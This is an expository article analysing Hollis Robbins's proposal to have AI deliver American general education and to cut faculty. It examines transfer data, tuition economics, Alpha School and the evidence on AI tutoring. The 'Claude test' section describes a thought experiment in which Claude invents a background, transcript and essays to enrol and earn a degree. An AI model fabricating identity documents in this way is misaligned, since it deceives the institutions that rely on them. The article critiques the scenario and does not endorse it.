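# Hollis Robbins's proposal to rebuild general education and faculty hiring around AI

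## Who Hollis Robbins is and how the proposal developed

Hollis Robbins, a professor of English at the University of Utah and a former dean, has proposed rebuilding American general education and faculty hiring around artificial intelligence. She has developed the proposal since 2023 in essays, magazine pieces and interviews, many of them on her Substack newsletter, "Anecdotal Value".

Robbins's field is American and African American literature. According to the author's note in her *Anecdotal Value*, she was dean of arts and humanities at Sonoma State University, in the California State University system, from 2018 to 2022, and later dean of the College of Humanities at the University of Utah. She has helped run the Black Periodical Literature Project at Harvard for two decades. By November 2025, when TaxProf Blog's *Hollis Robbins* (2025) recommended her to law professors, she had stepped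 back from senior administration to write and speak about the future of universities.

The proposal draws on Robbins's work as both a scholar and a dean. She told Jay Caspian Kang, who interviewed her for the New Yorker in *Why the Future of College Could Look Like OnlyFans* (2026), that perhaps three people alive know as much as she does about the African American sonnet. She has spent a lot of time quizzing language models on the subject to find the limits of their knowledge. As a dean at Sonoma State, she tried to set up a major in Native American studies. A professor from another university told her that part of the problem was that nobody could standardize the field. When Robbins said she did not know who the Native American Harriet Tubman was, the professor replied that there were a thousand of them. Robbins tells the story as an example of knowledge that a university cannot scale up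 or transfer.

The proposal starts from the claim that AI makes a large body of knowledge available to everyone at little or no cost. Robbins calls this knowledge the baseline, and it rises as the models improve. She argues that universities cannot keep charging tuition for teaching at the baseline. General education, the courses outside the major that every student must take, is at that level, so she proposes that AI deliver it under contract to the states that require it. Universities would spend their money on professors who can take students past the baseline. Professors who could not say what knowledge they have that AI lacks would lose their jobs.

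### General education in an American degree

A bachelor's degree in the United States takes about 120 credits, normally 40 three-credit courses over four years. The major accounts for only part of that. In *When AI can pass all online courses at all universities*, Robbins counts 28 to 40 credits as general education, or roughly a quarter to a third of the degree. Some states require slightly more. Alabama's statewide core, which covers writing, mathematics, the humanities and the natural and social sciences, comes to 41 or 42 credits.

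In the same essay, Robbins writes of students slogging through two years of mandatory general education, but her own count of 28 to 40 credits is about a year's work or somewhat more. A full-time student takes about 30 credits a year, and introductory courses for the major and free electives fill the rest of the first two years. By her figures, the proposal would remove a large part of the American degree, but well under half.

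At public universities, the state legislature or the state university system often has the final say over what general education must contain. It exercises this control partly through learning outcomes, which are published lists of what students should be able to do after a course. Robbins gave Kang an example from Utah, where the state system writes the outcomes. A student in a general education humanities course there should learn to "analyze humanities artifacts according to humanities methodologies", such as close analysis and interpretation, which in practice might mean writing a standard paper on a poem. This wording is useful because it fits any poem and any competent instructor, so two courses that share an outcome can count as the same course.

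Courses at different universities need to count as the same because, by Robbins's figure, almost 40 percent of American students transfer at least once, and they want their credits to transfer with them. Parents want this too, as a fallback. So the courses become more alike, and eventually it hardly matters who teaches them. Robbins sums this up by saying that universities tell students they are special and tell professors they are not.

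Asynchronous online courses have no live meetings. Students read or watch the material when they like, post comments on a discussion board and upload their assignments. These courses are cheap to run, and Robbins regards them as the part of the system that AI has already broken. Her favorite example is her hair stylist. Robbins's *Last Mile Education* describes how he takes eight classes over four semesters at a community college to complete his general education before he transfers to the University of Utah. He uses ChatGPT to summarize the films and write his papers. When he tries an in-person statistics review session, the instructor hands him a sheet that ChatGPT had plainly written, and he goes back to using ChatGPT himself. His transcript will list the courses but won't show whether he learned anything. One man's account, collected over two years of haircuts, cannot show how common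 this is, but it does show how a state requirement, interchangeable courses and transfer can combine with very little contact with anyone who knows the subject.

### From the 2023 notes to the break of February 2025

In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, the Chronicle of Higher Education, the main American newspaper about universities, ran a forum on how AI would change them. Robbins contributed, and in a 2026 post, *Universities would prefer not to*, she reprinted the 17 numbered notes she had written for it. As she remembers the forum, the general expectation was that universities would absorb AI much as they had the calculator.

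She began her notes with the claim that AI knows more than any one person, though every person knows things that AI does not. A large university may know more than AI, she wrote, but its knowledge is scattered among its people and departments. She then separated two jobs that professors usually combine, the teacher's job of transferring information and the scholar's job of producing knowledge, and expected the line between them to sharpen. She pictured knowledge as a pyramid, with most chatbot conversations at the very base. She thought scholars were best placed to spot the "blank spaces", the things nobody yet knows, and that students would have to read what AI had not. Some of her other notes were ordinary forecasts for the time, such as the decline of the essay as the default assignment and trouble for textbook publishers.

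Robbins next asked who owns the knowledge that AI lacks. In *Higher Ed Musings 9*, she argued that the quality of training data had become the bottleneck for language models, and that universities held some of the best of it in their unpublished research, laboratory methods, archives, and experts' heads. She estimated that elite private universities held perhaps 2 to 3 percent of all human knowledge and private companies perhaps 20 percent. She gives no source for either number, and it is hard to see how anyone would measure them. Her advice, which does not depend on these numbers, is that universities should wall off what they hold, use AI to map each field, and teach from the gaps. She thought older professors, trained before AI, might turn out to be the most valuable asset in higher education. She also wrote in the Chronicle in 2024 that universities should build private AI systems on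 their own libraries and archives.

"AI and the Last Mile", also from 2024, was about AI shopping assistants and the gap between the information a model has and what people on the spot know. It had little to do with universities. On November 28, 2024, Robbins published a sequel about subsidiarity, the principle that decisions belong with the people closest to the matter. According to the summary in Best of AI's *AI and the Last Mile 2* (2024), she used community banking and real estate as examples of trades where automated systems miss local facts. "Last mile" later became her name for the knowledge that a professor can offer and AI cannot.

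Robbins had been telling universities that they owned something valuable. In *It's later than you think* (2025), however, she calls general education courses indefensible, expects most lecture courses to disappear, and tells every professor to write a memo on what he or she knows that AI does not. Those who cannot do it, she writes, "have no place in the institution". She expects 60 to 70 percent of current faculty positions to go, a figure she gives after describing the smaller curriculum, without showing a calculation. The economics blog Marginal Revolution ran a long excerpt in February 2025, and the essay became the one that interviewers ask her about. A blogger who reposted it objected that it reduced higher education to knowledge transfer and would produce "student robots", but rather liked the idea of AI replacing administrators.

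### What Robbins means by AGI

The February essay relies on the term artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Higher Ed Musings 9*, Robbins had described AGI as a future development that better data might bring closer. In the February essay, she wrote that AGI systems were "launching now" and described them as able to reason, learn and solve problems in all domains at or above human level.

By AGI, Robbins must mean a system that knows what is generally known and can explain it to a student, which is weaker than that definition. Taken literally, the definition contradicts the rest of her argument. An AI at or above human level in every domain would at least equal the sonnet specialist too, except where the specialist had papers it had never seen, and very few professors could write a convincing memo. Yet Robbins also describes work for researchers who are ahead of AGI, and for scholars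 whose new interpretations "outstrip" its analysis.

Her later writing fits the weaker meaning. In the essay on online courses, she imagines the chatbot Claude enrolling for a degree and advises it to avoid dance, nursing and laboratory science. In 2026 she still saw a "shrinking but still important distance" between what AI can do and what it cannot. In her later essays she largely stopped using the term and wrote about "AI", ChatGPT or Claude instead.

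What Robbins means by AGI matters more for her proposed job cuts than for her plan to hand general education to AI. That plan requires only a system that can teach a first-year survey course well, so denying that AGI had arrived by February 2025 does not answer it. On the weak meaning, AI threatens the jobs of professors who mostly teach introductory material, while specialists are safe as long as the models cannot match their expertise. If Robbins meant the strong meaning, specialists would lose their jobs too, and her figure of 60 to 70 percent looks too low.

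### The essays and interviews since

"The Claude Test" (Robbins, 2025), published in *Anecdotal Value* on August 6, 2025, introduced the imaginary student and showed how far it could get through a degree. In the essay on online courses, Robbins also addressed state legislatures for the first time, asking them to take general education away from universities altogether. In *Last Mile Education*, she described how a professor would teach the last mile, which she put at the final 5 to 15 percent of knowledge on a subject. Students would arrive with the basics from AI, and the professor would pick readings to suit each student's interests. She also asked states to stop requiring standardized outcomes. In *The Two-Minute Mile Problem*, she argued that if students with AI tutors can learn at several times the usual pace, it no longer makes sense to measure credits in weeks of class or to build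 a four-year degree from them.

Robbins appeared in the Chronicle again on November 5, 2025, when its magazine section, the Chronicle Review, published Mounk, Narayanan and colleagues' *How AI Is Changing Higher Education* (2025), a forum of 15 scholars and administrators. Her piece, "Your Job Is to Stay Ahead of AI", is more cheerful than her usual writing. She wrote that the greatest benefit of generative AI is that it lets professors be scholars first and teachers second. In her account, universities once held most of the world's knowledge and are now responsible mainly for its frontier, a job they share with industry. She repeated her 2024 advice about private AI systems and predicted that the first university or consortium to build one would be ahead. In the same forum, the linguist Emily Bender argued that chatbots are antithetical to learning.

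In *The Rumsfeld Matrix*, Robbins redescribed general education as a bundle of "known knowns", or settled knowledge. On the podcast The Report Card, she and Nat Malkus discussed which human instructors AI might replace. In an April 16, 2026 post in *Anecdotal Value*, she considered college-educated parents, who remember what a degree used to include and can compare tuition with the price of an AI subscription. In the New Yorker interview of May 12, 2026, she described an apprenticeship model, in which a student picks a particular professor to learn from, and considered credentials issued by the professor instead of the university. In the 2026 post that reprinted the old notes, she added the charge that universities can be slow because they hold a monopoly on degrees.

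Her tone has varied over these years. The 2023 notes are calm, while the February 2025 essay allows "no middle ground". By *The Rumsfeld Matrix*, she was conceding that classroom teaching may build judgment and character, that it keeps professors current, and that students need concepts and vocabulary before they can see what is missing. Her forecast also softened. In the February essay, she predicted that most institutions would fail and the survivors would be unrecognizable. In May 2026, she told Kang that the big flagship universities would stay the same, partly because they have the football players, and that Utah would be fine. When he raised the 60 to 70 percent figure, she neither repeated nor withdrew it, and talked about how professors could set themselves apart.

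She also changed her mind about mentorship, or at least her emphasis. In February 2025 she described it as part of the "comfortable rhetoric" that might suffice for a four-year summer camp, and valued it only when it came from professors who knew more than AI. In the essay on online courses, she urges universities to commit more strongly to mentorship, community and ethical development. This is a broader case for keeping professors than the one in the memo, because a good mentor doesn't have to know anything that AI doesn't.

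Robbins has kept the idea that a university's value is its distance above the baseline. She presents this as her view all along, and the pyramid and blank spaces in the 2023 notes mostly support that. But the formula and the word "baseline" come from her 2026 commentary on the notes. The 17 notes contain nothing about general education or job cuts. They also don't include the claim that the base of the pyramid will keep rising, which is the part that should worry a professor who is only slightly above it.

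## Why Robbins thinks standardized teaching will lose its price

Robbins makes her economic argument in pieces, across several essays and interviews. Put together, it goes like this:

1. Students transfer a lot, and states make rules to help them, so courses at different colleges become equivalent.
2. If the courses are equivalent, it doesn't matter who teaches them.
3. Colleges that sell the same course can compete only on price.
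4. AI can supply that course for almost nothing.
5. Students therefore stop paying universities for it.

Good data exist on transfer. There is much less on what students think they are buying, and the conclusion depends heavily on that.

### How courses become interchangeable

In *Why sameness, not teaching, is the goal*, Robbins compares a state's system of course numbers and equivalency tables to a QR code. Once a course has its code, the college that receives the student accepts the credits regardless of where the course came from. The code doesn't record how good the instructor was or whether the student learned anything. The credits are the same whether an expert taught the course to a small class or a first-year graduate student taught it over Zoom.

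The Education Commission of the States' *50-State Comparison*, a 2022 review of state policies, found that at least 31 states have a core of lower-division courses that every public institution must accept. Robbins, citing the same comparison with a 2024 update, puts the number at 38.

The official data roughly support Robbins's claim that almost 40 percent of students transfer at least once. Her source, the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Transfer & Mobility* (2015), followed 3.6 million students who started college in 2008 and found that 37.2 percent changed institutions within six years. Shapiro, Dundar and colleagues' *Transfer & Mobility* (2018) found 38.0 percent for students who started in 2011. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, estimated 35 percent for 2004 to 2009 in *Higher Education* (2017).

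The Clearinghouse, though, counts any change of institution as a transfer, whether or not any credits moved. This includes a university student who takes one summer course at a community college and returns in the fall, and more than a third of the moves from public four-year universities to two-year colleges were of this kind. Among students who always studied full time, Shapiro and colleagues found a transfer rate of only 28.7 percent. The figures are also old. The Postsecondary National Policy Institute's *Transfer Students in Higher Education* (2026) counted nearly 1.3 million transfers in fall 2024, the most since 2019 but fewer than the nearly 1.5 million in 2014.

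A bigger problem for the argument is that credits often don't transfer. GAO estimated that students who transferred lost 43 percent of their credits on average, and 37 percent when they moved between public schools. Robbins cites the 43 percent figure as evidence that the transfer system wastes money, but it also counts against her claim that courses have become interchangeable, because a university that rejects a course evidently doesn't consider it equivalent to its own. The people GAO interviewed said students have trouble transferring credits where there is no statewide policy or agreement between the schools. So her claim probably holds best for general education at public universities within one state, which is also the part Robbins most wants to hand to AI.

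Robbins estimates that making credits portable costs $2 to $3 billion a year in transfer staff, software and committee time. She gets most of that by assuming that a mid-sized campus spends $500,000 to $1 million and scaling up to the whole country. Spending at that rate would total $1.95 to $3.9 billion across all 3,900 degree-granting institutions, or $0.95 to $1.9 billion across the 1,900 public ones. Robbins picks a range in between, adds something for state offices, and admits that the result is rough. She objects that the roughly 65 percent of students who never transfer pay for it too, though they may still benefit from having had the option to leave. The education blogger Stephen Downes found it a mystery that she could write the essay without mentioning the Bologna process, under which European countries made their degrees and credits comparable. That process would have been a useful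 test of whether comparable credits make courses the same.

Robbins argues that knowledge no other college sells would keep its price. Her example is the Native American studies major she tried to set up at Sonoma State. A course about one local woman of a hundred years ago has no equivalent at a college in another state. She told Kang that her friends with BMWs have to go to the BMW shop, because the parts are specific to BMWs. But the lack of an equivalent also makes such a course harder to offer, because a student who leaves may not be able to use the credits anywhere else.

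### What students are paying for

Cheap substitutes for introductory courses already sell well. Kyle Saunders's *The Sanctioned Hack of Higher Education and AIM* discusses Sophia, a company that sells fast online courses for college credit. Sophia has hundreds of thousands of paying users, and a journalist finished one of its courses in an afternoon. This is the price competition that Robbins describes. But the credits are only useful to Sophia's customers if a university counts them toward a degree.

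Students are still paying for university. Total enrollment grew 1.0 percent in fall 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT came out, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Fall Undergraduate Enrollment Shows Overall Growth Despite Decline at Private Colleges* (2026). Community colleges and public universities, where state transfer rules apply, gained undergraduates. These schools are usually cheaper than private colleges, so the numbers are consistent with students shopping on price, but not with students having decided that general education is worthless.

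One explanation is that students were never mainly buying information. Universities have put whole courses online for free for more than a decade, and students still pay tuition. Economists have long argued that a degree is partly a signal to employers that the graduate could get in and finish, which a weaker candidate would have found too hard. Sex, Drugs and Economics' *Does the future of higher education look more like one-on-one mentoring?* (2026), a blog post by an economics lecturer, applies this idea to Robbins's argument. The lecturer argues that if every university teaches the same material, most of the signal comes from admission, so a Harvard student has most of it on the first day.

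Under the signalling theory, free chemistry lessons don't threaten Harvard. They don't much threaten the return on a typical degree either, which the research group Ithaka S+R, citing the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, puts at about 12.5 percent for the median graduate. Colleges that admit nearly everyone are more vulnerable. Admission there signals very little, so the degree has to signal that the student passed the courses, and AI can now pass many of them. The theory therefore undercuts Robbins's argument for selective universities but strengthens it for the rest.

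AI also can't supply campus life. Robbins agrees that people who can afford fraternities and football will keep paying for them. She calls much of this "very hollow" but concedes that it may get a student a job.

### The Rumsfeld matrix

Robbins thinks universities invest in the wrong kind of knowledge, and she uses a grid to show it. Its categories come from Donald Rumsfeld, who as US defense secretary distinguished known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns in a 2002 briefing. The philosopher Slavoj Žižek later added a fourth category, unknown knowns. In Robbins's grid, "known" means known to the university, including its library, departments and archives, even if no freshman knows it.

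The known knowns are the contents of general education, such as Plato or the periodic table. Robbins complains that legislators fight over what belongs in general education but never over whether it is the right place to invest.

Unknown knowns are things a university has but can't find or use, such as badly cataloged archives, unmaintained datasets, and expertise unknown outside a department. AI can help with searching and translation, while students build indexes and work out where documents came from.

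Known unknowns are recognized gaps in knowledge, like the cause of a disease or the best design for a fusion reactor. Universities already stake money and prestige on filling them. AI can speed up the reading and suggest hypotheses, and faculty and students can run the experiments and check the results.

Unknown unknowns are questions that nobody has thought to ask. Robbins would put students in places where strange results are likely and require them to record those results, so nobody dismisses them as noise. She expects that no company will fund this.

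Robbins says "hundreds of millions of dollars" a year go into teaching students known knowns. She gives no source, and as a national figure it must be far too low. Spread over 3,900 institutions, $500 million is about $128,000 each, less than the $160,000 she gives as the average salary of a full professor. Her figure is also a fraction of what she thinks colleges spend on transfer paperwork. An accurate figure would strengthen her case, but no one seems to have one.

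Robbins concedes that students need the known knowns before they can work in the other three quadrants, so they would still have to learn chemistry. Kang objected that people still play chess although computers play it better, and that his daughter should learn the foundations too. In reply, Robbins described a class where the mentor doesn't have to teach Chemistry 101 and moves quickly to something new, like 3-D printing a material nobody has printed before. That works only if AI has taught the student Chemistry 101 properly.

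General education also doesn't fit as neatly into one quadrant as the matrix suggests. A reader of the essay replied that his daughter, a freshman at the University of North Carolina, found some of her required courses as dull as Robbins says. In another required course, the professor had the class read material in the university archives that supposedly no one had read before. By Robbins's definitions, that general education course deals with unknown knowns.

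### Who pays for the seminars

Robbins wants universities to shift investment out of known knowns. This assumes that teaching them uses up money, but large introductory courses may well bring money in.

In an invented example, a university charges $1,000 a seat and spends $30,000 to teach any course, whatever its size. A lecture with 300 students brings in $300,000 and leaves $270,000. A seminar with 15 students brings in $15,000 and loses $15,000, so one lecture covers the losses of 18 seminars. If students start getting the lecture from AI for free, the university must charge $2,000 a seat for the seminar to break even. Even if the university kept the lecture but competition from AI pushed its price down to $200 a seat, it would leave only $30,000, enough to cover the losses of two seminars.

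A student who takes one lecture and one seminar gains nothing from the change, since the total is $2,000 either way. The university's teaching costs fall by about 5 percent, from $570,000 for 19 courses to $540,000 for 18, because AI has replaced only the cheapest teaching on campus, which cost $100 a student. The change benefits students who take lectures but never get to a seminar, for instance because they drop out. They no longer pay for other people's seminars.

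Real budgets are more complicated, because state money covers part of the cost at public universities and general education includes small writing classes that may make no surplus. But the lecture in the example is not unusually large. The lecturer at Sex, Drugs and Economics has more than 350 students in first-year economics and says there isn't enough time to mentor them all. Robbins knows about these incentives, and in her essay on online courses she predicts that universities won't give them up soon because "human teaching is expensive while online is profitable". She doesn't apply this reasoning to the seminars. If a state takes general education away and gives the money to an AI company, the university she wants to keep will have to raise its prices or find another subsidy.

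Ithaka S+R is more hopeful that AI will eventually save colleges money on administration and routine teaching, which they could spend on mentoring. It also warns that AI may raise costs first, and that colleges could keep the cheaper version of education without adding mentoring.

### The degree monopoly

Universities ought to be in a hurry if standardized teaching is about to lose its price, but they aren't. In August 2026, Robbins argued that they can wait because nobody else can grant degrees.

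She compares them to the British Post Office. In 1877, after the Post Office had spent nearly £11 million nationalizing the telegraph, Alexander Graham Bell's agent offered the government the telephone, and the government turned it down. Two years later a parliamentary committee asked the Post Office's electrician, William Preece, whether the public would take to the telephone. Preece, who had one at home, said he thought it would not, because Britain had plenty of messenger boys. By 1970, Robbins writes, only 35 percent of British families had a phone, compared with 90 percent of American ones. In her footnotes, she cites a revisionist history that questions this account of delay.

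As evidence that universities are stalling, Robbins cites the Digital Education Council's *AI in Higher Education Global Survey 2026* (2026), which covered 27,284 students and 18,114 faculty in 35 countries. Only 29 percent of students thought their instructors well equipped to guide them on AI, and in the United States and Canada only 17 percent did. Robbins reports these figures correctly but misreads another result. She writes that only 35 percent of students said even some of their assessments reflect the work they expect to do with AI. That 35 percent chose "some", while another 18 percent said "many" and 10 percent said "most", so the total is 63 percent.

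She also writes that support for banning AI is highest in the United States and Canada. The survey asked students whether they would be disappointed if their institution prohibited AI, and 55 percent there said they would not. *Worldwide, faculty express optimism about AI; in the U.S., not so much*, a summary from the University of Kansas Center for Teaching Excellence, also describes this as support for a ban, but students who wouldn't be disappointed by a ban may not want one.

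Other answers in the survey fit poorly with Robbins's argument. In the United States and Canada, 81 percent of students worry that AI could make learning shallow. Of those who have had AI in their courses, 42 percent found it mostly a novelty with little benefit. Robbins expects these students to leave human teachers for AI, but they seem less keen on it than students anywhere else.

The comparison to the Post Office's monopoly also seems to conflict with Robbins's 2025 prediction that most institutions will fail. The Post Office kept its monopoly for generations despite poor service, so if universities are like it, they should last a long time.

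The two claims can be reconciled, because the Post Office was one organization and American higher education is about 3,900. Their shared right to grant degrees protects them from outsiders but doesn't protect a weak college from a strong one. More than 150 colleges have closed or merged since 2016, according to the KU Center for Teaching Excellence. But that is about 15 a year, and at that rate it would take 130 years to lose half. For most to fail within a few decades, closures and mergers would have to happen much faster. The most likely causes would be a state ordering its universities to accept AI-taught credits, or students refusing to enroll. Robbins told Kang that she expects no change unless students refuse.

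Forecasts like hers have a poor record. In the early 2010s, when free online courses were new, the founder of the course company Udacity predicted that only ten universities would be left in the world in fifty years. In *Doctored Doom*, Audrey Watters recalls working out what that would take. Among other things, the United States would have to end state and federal funding and give up college sports in their current form, since ten universities would be too few for a season of football bowl games.

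### Who survives, and "OnlyProfessors"

Robbins, too, thinks sports will help some universities survive. She expects Utah, a flagship with a football team, to pick up "the lifeboats from the places that crumble". She thinks colleges that sell an experience will keep the customers who can afford it, and that small new institutes will open on the model of the Alpha School in Austin, where children learn with AI for two hours a day and spend the rest of the day on other activities.

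Robbins's most radical possibility is that credentials could come from individual professors instead of universities. In March 2026 she had dinner in Austin with a group of what she calls "twenty-five-year-old billionaires", who were asking why a credential should come from an institution. One of them named the idea "OnlyProfessors", after OnlyFans, the site where subscribers pay individual performers. Robbins told Kang that this is a real alternative, since universities are too constrained by transfer agreements to change by themselves.

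Sex, Drugs and Economics points out that an employer would have to trust the credential, which is harder the more specialized the professor is. Few employers could judge the worth of a certificate from Robbins in the African American sonnet. A university solves this problem by vouching for professors employers have never heard of. A professor could also build a reputation by turning most applicants away, but then the students who most need a credential wouldn't get one.

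When Kang asked whether OnlyProfessors would be a good outcome, Robbins said she worries about "the great middle of America". The students in that group are presumably those who can't get into a flagship or pay for a private mentor, and who now go to a regional public university. In the invented budget above, they can pay $1,000 for a seminar but not $2,000. Ithaka S+R describes the same risk, that students with money will keep their seminars, advisers and internships while poorer ones get automated substitutes.

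## Moving general education from universities to AI

Robbins wants AI to teach general education, but most of her argument is about whether AI can pass it. A chatbot that can write an A paper for a history survey may or may not be able to teach a freshman to write one. There is good evidence that AI can pass many of these courses, but the plan depends on its ability to teach them, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

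### The Claude test

In "The Claude Test", Robbins asks what would happen if an AI tried to enroll at a university, do the work and earn a degree. Her essay on online courses describes the same scenario. The New Savanna blog post *College and University* (2025) correctly calls the test a thought experiment, since Robbins describes no real enrollment and reports no grades on real coursework.

As Robbins tells it, Claude first invents a background, a high school transcript and personal essays, though many public universities, including those in the California State University (CSU) system, don't ask for an essay. It enrolls in asynchronous general education courses, absorbs the readings instantly, posts on the discussion boards and submits its assignments on time. To get approval for a major such as mathematics or computer science, it persuades an advisor to work with it online. It takes eight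 courses a semester and finishes its 40 courses in five semesters. The advisor and the registrar check that it has passed enough courses, and the trustees confer the degree.

Claude has trouble wherever universities or professors want to see a person developing. Selective universities ask what an applicant would add to campus life. Professors consider effort and improvement, and whether a student seems to be thinking or just "going through the motions". Robbins assumes that somebody eventually agrees, and that the university accepts simulated lab work or waives participation. She also has Claude take proctored exams but doesn't explain what the proctor would see. An instructor who teaches finance in person and takes attendance replied that Claude would fail.

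These obstacles don't much affect Robbins's main inference, which needs only the online courses. She argues that "if Claude can pass it easily, so can students, using Claude", and that seems right. But her further conclusion that these courses perform "neither information transfer nor human development" doesn't follow. Suppose 100 students take an online chemistry course, and 60 do the work while 40 leave it to Claude. The course has still taught 60 people some chemistry, although the transcripts don't show which 60. The Claude test is a good argument that the credit no longer proves anything, but it can't measure what students learned.

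People who run general education largely agree with Robbins about the credit. Laugen (2026), who directs the general education program at Metropolitan State University of Denver, told colleagues in *General Studies Assessment in an AI World* that AI tools easily meet many of its learning outcomes, such as describing foundational concepts in the social and behavioral sciences. Laugen wants tasks that people complete themselves, in unpredictable contexts and over several rounds. A commentary on AI from MSU Denver (2026) goes further than Robbins, arguing that asynchronous assessment must change in every course format. A take-home essay for a small seminar is also asynchronous, so AI can complete some of the assessments in the teaching that Robbins wants universities to keep.

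### The hair stylist and the 92 percent

Robbins's hair stylist is better evidence than the imaginary Claude because he actually passed his classes. He took eight at a community college, which would be about 24 credits at the usual three each, or most of a general education program. He didn't read the textbook for American history, and his best information for a course on the history of illegal substances came from another client, a defense attorney.

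Robbins says she supports "100%" a student who used ChatGPT in his courses. She thinks his instructors were making little effort, so she sees no reason why he shouldn't do the same. She counts the taxpayers who subsidize the courses among those who lose out. She says she neither encouraged nor discouraged his use of ChatGPT, but told him he should be getting far more feedback.

She also calls him a success story, since he learned something while completing his requirements. But he is an adult who runs his own business, and he talked monthly with a literature professor for two years. Through those conversations he learned to look things up on JSTOR and Google Scholar, which most students using ChatGPT would have to discover for themselves. His case shows that a student can earn credits without the teacher, but it is poor evidence that a chatbot alone can provide an education.

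To show that he is typical, Robbins writes, without citing a source, that over 92 percent of students use generative AI for coursework. In *The Two-Minute Mile Problem*, she applies the same figure to high school students. The figure may come from a 2025 survey by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, in which 92 percent of about 1,000 UK undergraduates said they used AI in some form. If so, it doesn't cover American students or high school students.

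Even if the 92 percent figure is accurate, it doesn't show how much AI has replaced teachers, since it would count a student who asked AI just once to explain a statistics term. Robbins estimates, apparently by guesswork, that the heaviest AI users now get only half of their course content from the teacher and syllabus, and perhaps 20 percent in a general education course.

### What the states would buy

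Robbins proposes supplying general education separately from the rest of the degree. State legislatures would contract with AI firms to deliver the content they now require universities to teach, preferably while students are still in high school. Universities would stop offering asynchronous courses and concentrate on mentorship and community. The degree would then certify what Robbins calls "genuine human transformation".

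Robbins has worked out a more technical version for CSU. Arturo Hernandez describes it in Psychology Today's *AI in Education Is an Unknown, Humans Are Not* (2026) as a detailed roadmap for meeting the system's general education requirements with AI-driven "microservices", small programs that each do one job. The roadmap includes competency rubrics, which set out what a student must be able to do, and software that assesses the work automatically. Readers of a related proposal took it to mean that AI would lead each student through a dialogue and base the assessment on the student's prompts.

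Under the proposal, the state would supply the requirements, AI would teach the courses, and other software would grade students' work against a rubric. How credit would work is the hardest part to specify. If general education leaves the university, a 120-credit degree loses 28 to 40 credits by Robbins's count. The university could award a degree of 80 to 92 credits, or it could accept the AI courses as transfer credit. The second option would be easier in the many states that already require their public universities to accept one another's general education courses, because the legislature would only have to add one more provider.

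Transfer credit would preserve the committees and equivalency rules that Robbins blames for making courses generic. The contract with the AI firm would also have to specify what students should learn, which would bring back the standardized outcomes she wants states to drop. A competency rubric is a more detailed version of such outcomes. She could consistently want standards for the AI courses and freedom for the professors, but the state would then still need its committees and equivalency rules, at least for general education.

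Moving the courses to high school, which is free in the public system, could save students who finish them there about a year of university tuition. The move wouldn't help people who have already left school, such as the hair stylist, so the state would need a second route for adults. Universities would also lose the large lectures that may help pay for seminars.

### Faster degrees and Alpha School

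Robbins sees no reason for all students to spend the same amount of time on the standard material if they can learn it from AI. American colleges measure courses in credit hours, which descend from the Carnegie Unit, an old standard based on class time. In *The Two-Minute Mile Problem*, she asks whether a student who masters calculus in six weeks should get the same three credits as one who takes sixteen, and how a university would charge for it. She told Kang that a student might get through everything in eighteen months.

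Robbins's essay consists largely of 25 questions for university presidents, and many of them raise obstacles to her plan. Federal financial aid depends on credit hours and enrollment periods, so a student who finishes early might lose some of it. Medical and law schools might not recognize the transcript. Some students might arrive as young as 11. She also asks what it would cost to replace lecture courses of 30 students per teacher with research apprenticeships of five. If teachers' pay and teaching loads stayed the same, the apprenticeships would cost six times as much per student.

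Robbins's main evidence that students can learn faster is Alpha School, where she says pupils learn at 2.6 to 5 times the usual rate. Dividing the eight semesters of a degree by 2.6 gives about three semesters, or roughly her eighteen months. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Review*, a long account by a parent who enrolled children at Alpha, the 2.6 figure comes from the school's publicity. The parent was impressed by the school but not by its advertising. Most children there do academic work from a little after nine until noon or 12:30, according to a passage quoted in *A review of Alpha School*, although the school advertises two hours a day.

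Nobody outside the company can properly check the learning rates. Scientific American's *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?* reports that Alpha has released strong scores on a standard test of math and reading, but not the underlying data. Andrew McEachin, who helped develop the test, says the scores may reflect which students attend. This is a serious concern because tuition at most campuses is $40,000 to $75,000 a year. Alpha has begun trying versions of its model in public schools in Houston and in Springfield, Massachusetts, which should provide better evidence.

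Alpha is also a strange precedent for teaching by ChatGPT or Claude. The newsletter Austin Scholar, defending the school, says that no part of Alpha's program uses chatbots to teach students. The school's own *Alpha Bans ChatGPT in Academics* distinguishes ChatGPT from Alpha's AI tutors. An education researcher who saw Alpha's math instruction told Scientific American that it resembled established adaptive software such as IXL, which adjusts exercises to the pupil. Even if Alpha's numbers hold up, they concern children learning math and reading, and speeding up a college philosophy course is a different task.

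A reader who studied in Germany 30 years ago told Robbins about a simpler way to shorten a degree. The reader could earn credit for a course by passing its final exam, without registering or attending, and saved more than a year this way. In many of the harder courses, 30 to 50 percent of students failed. The system worked without AI, but it depended on exams that were hard to pass without knowing the material.

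### Whether AI can teach the courses

Hernandez, a psychologist, likes the Rumsfeld matrix but objects that Robbins treats AI instruction as an established alternative when it isn't one yet. He points to a re-analysis of the research in which, according to a summary of his Psychology Today article, the learning gains shrink greatly after correction for publication bias and may be indistinguishable from zero. Publication bias arises because journals and researchers prefer to publish impressive results, which makes the average published result too high.

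The study appears to be *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, in which František Bartoš and colleagues re-examined 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses. Most of those meta-analyses had reported that AI helps students learn, but Bartoš and colleagues found severe publication bias and extreme variation between the studies. Another meta-analysis, on the benefits of ChatGPT, has since been retracted by the journal that published it, as 404 Media reported in *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education*.

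These results are a serious problem for the claim that research has proved AI teaching works. They are less of a problem for Robbins, because her plan only requires AI to match a cheap asynchronous course at a lower price, not to improve on ordinary teaching. If adding AI to a class produces no gain, that doesn't settle whether AI could replace the class. And because the results vary so much, some AI tutors could be very good and others harmful even if the average effect is near zero.

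Two randomized trials from 2025 suggest that the design of an AI tutor matters. Greg Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues tested an AI tutor in an introductory physics course at Harvard. Each of the 194 students did one lesson at home with the tutor and another in class, and half did them in the reverse order. The classroom lesson used active learning, in which students work on problems together, so the tutor was compared with something stronger than a lecture. The students' median learning gain was more than twice as high with the tutor.

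The result is impressive and comes from the kind of college course Robbins has in mind. But the study covered two lessons, with tests soon afterward, and Harvard students are not typical of those who take general education online. The instructors had also given the tutor careful directions and worked solutions. Kestin warned in Scientific American that students who learn and take tests under similar conditions can develop "brittle knowledge" that they can't apply elsewhere. Miller uses AI and recorded lectures for the basics so that she can spend class time on harder work, much as Robbins recommends, but she asked what the point would be without a relationship between teacher and student.

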